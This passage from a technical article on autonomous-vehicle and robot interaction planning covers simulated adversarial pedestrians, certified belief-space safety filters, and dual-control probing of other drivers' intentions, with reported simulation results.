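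In one trial, the adversary alternated between pedestrian-like and rider-like movements for 4.4 seconds. The robot then steered left, which drew the adversary into moving in a direction that only a pedestrian could. A pedestrian couldn't come back quickly, so the robot turned right and passed in front.

Few pedestrians try to cause a collision, but a hesitant one can be as hard to predict as one who does. *Deceptive Path Planning* (2025) notes that earlier work on inferring intent assumes people move optimally towards their goals. It adds that physical constraints limit deception, because an agent has to balance misleading movements with reaching its goal.

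A greater danger is a person who moves like a pedestrian until the robot rules out that they are a rider, and then speeds off at 8 m/s. This behaviour violates the inference hypothesis. Hu and colleagues tested such violations, along with less hostile behaviour, in 1,000 trials for each combination in the table. The table shows the percentage of trials in which the robot hit the person or left the road.

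| Simulated person | Plans for most likely type | Drops unlikely types permanently | Guards against all types | Belief-space policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary that obeys the hypothesis | 40.7% | 31.2% | 22.3% | 5.7% |
| Adversary that may break it | 62.5% | 51.3% | 8.1% | 36.4% |
| Adversary trained without beliefs | 5.2% | 1.5% | 7.4% | 1.0% |
| Heads for a goal, with some randomness | 10.3% | 6.0% | 5.2% | 0.5% |

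The belief-space policy was the safest except when the adversary could violate the hypothesis. In that case it failed more than four times as often as the policy that guarded against all types. The all-types policy finished safely in only 15.6% of trials, mostly because it ran out of time.

Hu and colleagues also applied their method to a neural network that predicts traffic. The network gives 64 possible futures for the other car, each described by three numbers. Adding eight numbers for the physical state brings the total to 200 dimensions. The simulated driver learned to make small movements that caused large changes in the robot's predictions. The robot crossed safely in the examples shown, but all the tests were at one intersection, and the learned policy comes with no guarantee.

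### Certifying safety where inference works

In June 2026, Hu published a way to certify a belief-space filter even though its inference and neural networks make mistakes. The method starts with the binomial test from the previous section. Hu simulated 20,000 ten-second encounters with a fixed adversary, starting from states where the learned V was at least 0.1. The robot failed in 438 of them, which certifies a safety rate of at least 97.34% with confidence 1 − 10^-5.

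Inference errors accounted for most of the failures. The robot failed in 338 of the 475 encounters (71%) in which the person acted outside the limits it had inferred, and in 100 of the other 19,525 (0.5%). Requiring V to be at least 0.7 would raise the certified rate to 98.7%, but would also exclude many states where inference works well.

Hu instead trained a classifier on a million simulated starting states to predict whether the robot's inference would hold for a whole encounter. In a separate test, the classifier rejected 4.67% of states and made the wrong prediction for 0.92%. Hu then simulated another 20,000 encounters, starting only from states that passed both the V check and the classifier. The robot failed in 107 of them. The certified upper limit on the failure rate fell from 2.66% to 0.79%, with no change to the filter. Inference was still wrong in 101 of the 107 failures.

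This certificate doesn't cover the excluded states. If an encounter starts in one of them, the robot has to hand control to a human or switch to a more cautious filter. A driverless car may only be able to switch filters. If 4.67% of encounters started in excluded states and the cautious filter failed in 30% of those, those failures would add 1.4 percentage points to the overall failure rate and cancel most of the improvement.

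The certificate also assumes that real encounters start from the same distribution as the simulated ones, and that the robot's actions don't change the distribution of encounters. The second assumption fails when people respond to the robot, so Hu suggests extending the method with techniques for this kind of feedback from Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues and from Binny and Dixit. Some other methods recalibrate while the robot operates, but Cherenson and Panagou note that one of them, AdaptNC, guarantees only a long-run average error rate. Failures could still be frequent for a period even if that average is low.

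As with the earlier certificates, the rate applies only to the simulated adversary. Hu expects failures to be no more frequent with less aggressive people, and the 0.5% failure rate with people heading for a goal is consistent with this.

### Acting to gain information

A robot can also learn by prompting a response, as the most detailed of Qi and colleagues' planners does when it briefly accelerates at a merge. Control engineers call this dual control, because a single action both advances the task and gathers information.

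Suppose waiting behind the other car costs the robot 2, a crash costs 100, and merging in front of a driver who yields costs nothing. A small probe costs 0.3 and reveals whether the driver is aggressive. If the probability of an aggressive driver is q, the expected costs are

go without probing: 100q

wait: 2

probe, then decide: 0.3 + 2q

With even odds, probing is the best choice, with a cost of 1.3, and it remains the best while q is between about 0.3% and 85%. Outside that range, the robot is already sure enough that the answer would reduce its expected cost by less than the 0.3 that probing adds.

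Real probes rarely give such a clear answer, so the planner must consider how each possible response would change its belief and later choices. Hu and Fisac (2022), in *Active Uncertainty Reduction for Human-Robot Interaction*, explain that dividing beliefs into a grid makes the computation grow exponentially. They instead use a scenario tree that updates the belief only during the first few steps. In an example with two such steps, the robot learned less about a driver who preferred the left lane, because that driver's movements depended less on what the robot did.

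Planners that update beliefs inside the tree use implicit dual control. They probe only when they expect it to improve the overall outcome, as in the example above. Explicit dual control gives an ordinary planner an extra reward for gaining information. In one version, the reward is proportional to the product of the two types' probabilities, which is 0.25 at even odds but about 0.055 when one type has a probability of 1/17.

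Qi and colleagues compared the two approaches in the 600 simulated merges described earlier. The explicit planner took 0.434 seconds per step, less than half as long as the implicit one. It merged in front slightly more often, in 47.3% of runs, but its overall driving cost was 17% higher. The researchers say it sometimes probed unnecessarily.

Wang, Chakravarty and Lyu (2026), in *When to Probe and When to Act*, use one measure of uncertainty to control both probing and caution. They describe the driver's hidden characteristic with a single number and define the robot's clarity about it as 1/(1 + variance). The planner is penalised for low clarity and must keep an extra safety margin proportional to the variance. If the variance falls from 1 to 0.25, clarity rises from 0.5 to 0.8 and the extra margin shrinks by three quarters. The robot therefore stops probing gradually, with no need for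 a separate rule.

In 500 simulated merges per method, this planner succeeded in 94.6% and collided in 1.2%. The closest competitor succeeded in 92.6% and collided in 1.4%, a difference of one collision. It took 0.08 seconds per solution, compared with 0.32 for this planner. A more informative test removed parts of the new planner. With a fixed safety margin, the robot collided in 0.5% of merges and took 7.9 seconds on average. With the adaptive margin, it collided in 0.9% and took 5.6 seconds. The adaptive margin made the robot faster but may have made it slightly less safe. The simulations had only two vehicles, and the method assumes that the driver's characteristic stays the same during the encounter.

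Probing takes the robot closer to other agents, so it can trigger the safety filter. Hu (2025) warns in *From Gambits to Assurances* that a planner that ignores close calls may keep triggering overrides and lose performance. *Active Uncertainty Reduction for Safe and Efficient Interaction Planning* (Hu, Isele and colleagues, 2023) presents a "shielding-aware" version of dual control, which predicts when the filter would intervene and tries to avoid last-minute manoeuvres that reduce performance.

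### Probing on roads with several lanes

With several lanes and drivers, the planner also has to make discrete choices, such as which lane to use and whether to pass ahead of each car, behind it or to one side. *GNN-Accelerated Mixed-Integer Dual MPC for Interactive Driving* (Zhu, Qi and colleagues, September 2026) combines these choices with implicit dual control. The planner considers up to five other drivers, each cautious or aggressive, on a three-lane motorway. Its scenario tree has 31 nodes and 819 integer variables.

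The solver uses branch and bound, which splits the possible choices into groups and discards any group that can't contain the best solution. To shorten this search, the researchers trained a graph neural network on 1,000 solved problems to predict the best lane changes and positions relative to other cars. The computer fixes any choice predicted with at least 95% confidence, and the solver determines the rest.

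On 411 new problems, the network fixed 76.3% of the integer decisions, and 99.95% of those it fixed matched the optimal solution. The mistakes worsened the planner's objective value by at most 0.008%. Solving the full problem took about 0.4 to 3 seconds, while most of the reduced problems took 0.3 to 0.65 seconds. The average speedup was 2.5 times, with up to 10 times on the hardest problems. But on the laptop processor used in the tests, even the reduced problems took longer than the planner's 0.2-second time step.

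In a simulated roundabout, the robot moved towards the exit lane to see whether another driver would yield. It took the exit if the driver was cautious and went round again if the driver was aggressive.

The motorway tree covers only a small sample of what the other drivers might do. Five drivers, each of one of two types, allow 32 combinations, but the tree's size implies that it includes only two sampled responses at each of its two branching steps, or four futures. The model also leaves out how the other drivers respond to one another, so it can't represent one driver braking because another has cut in.
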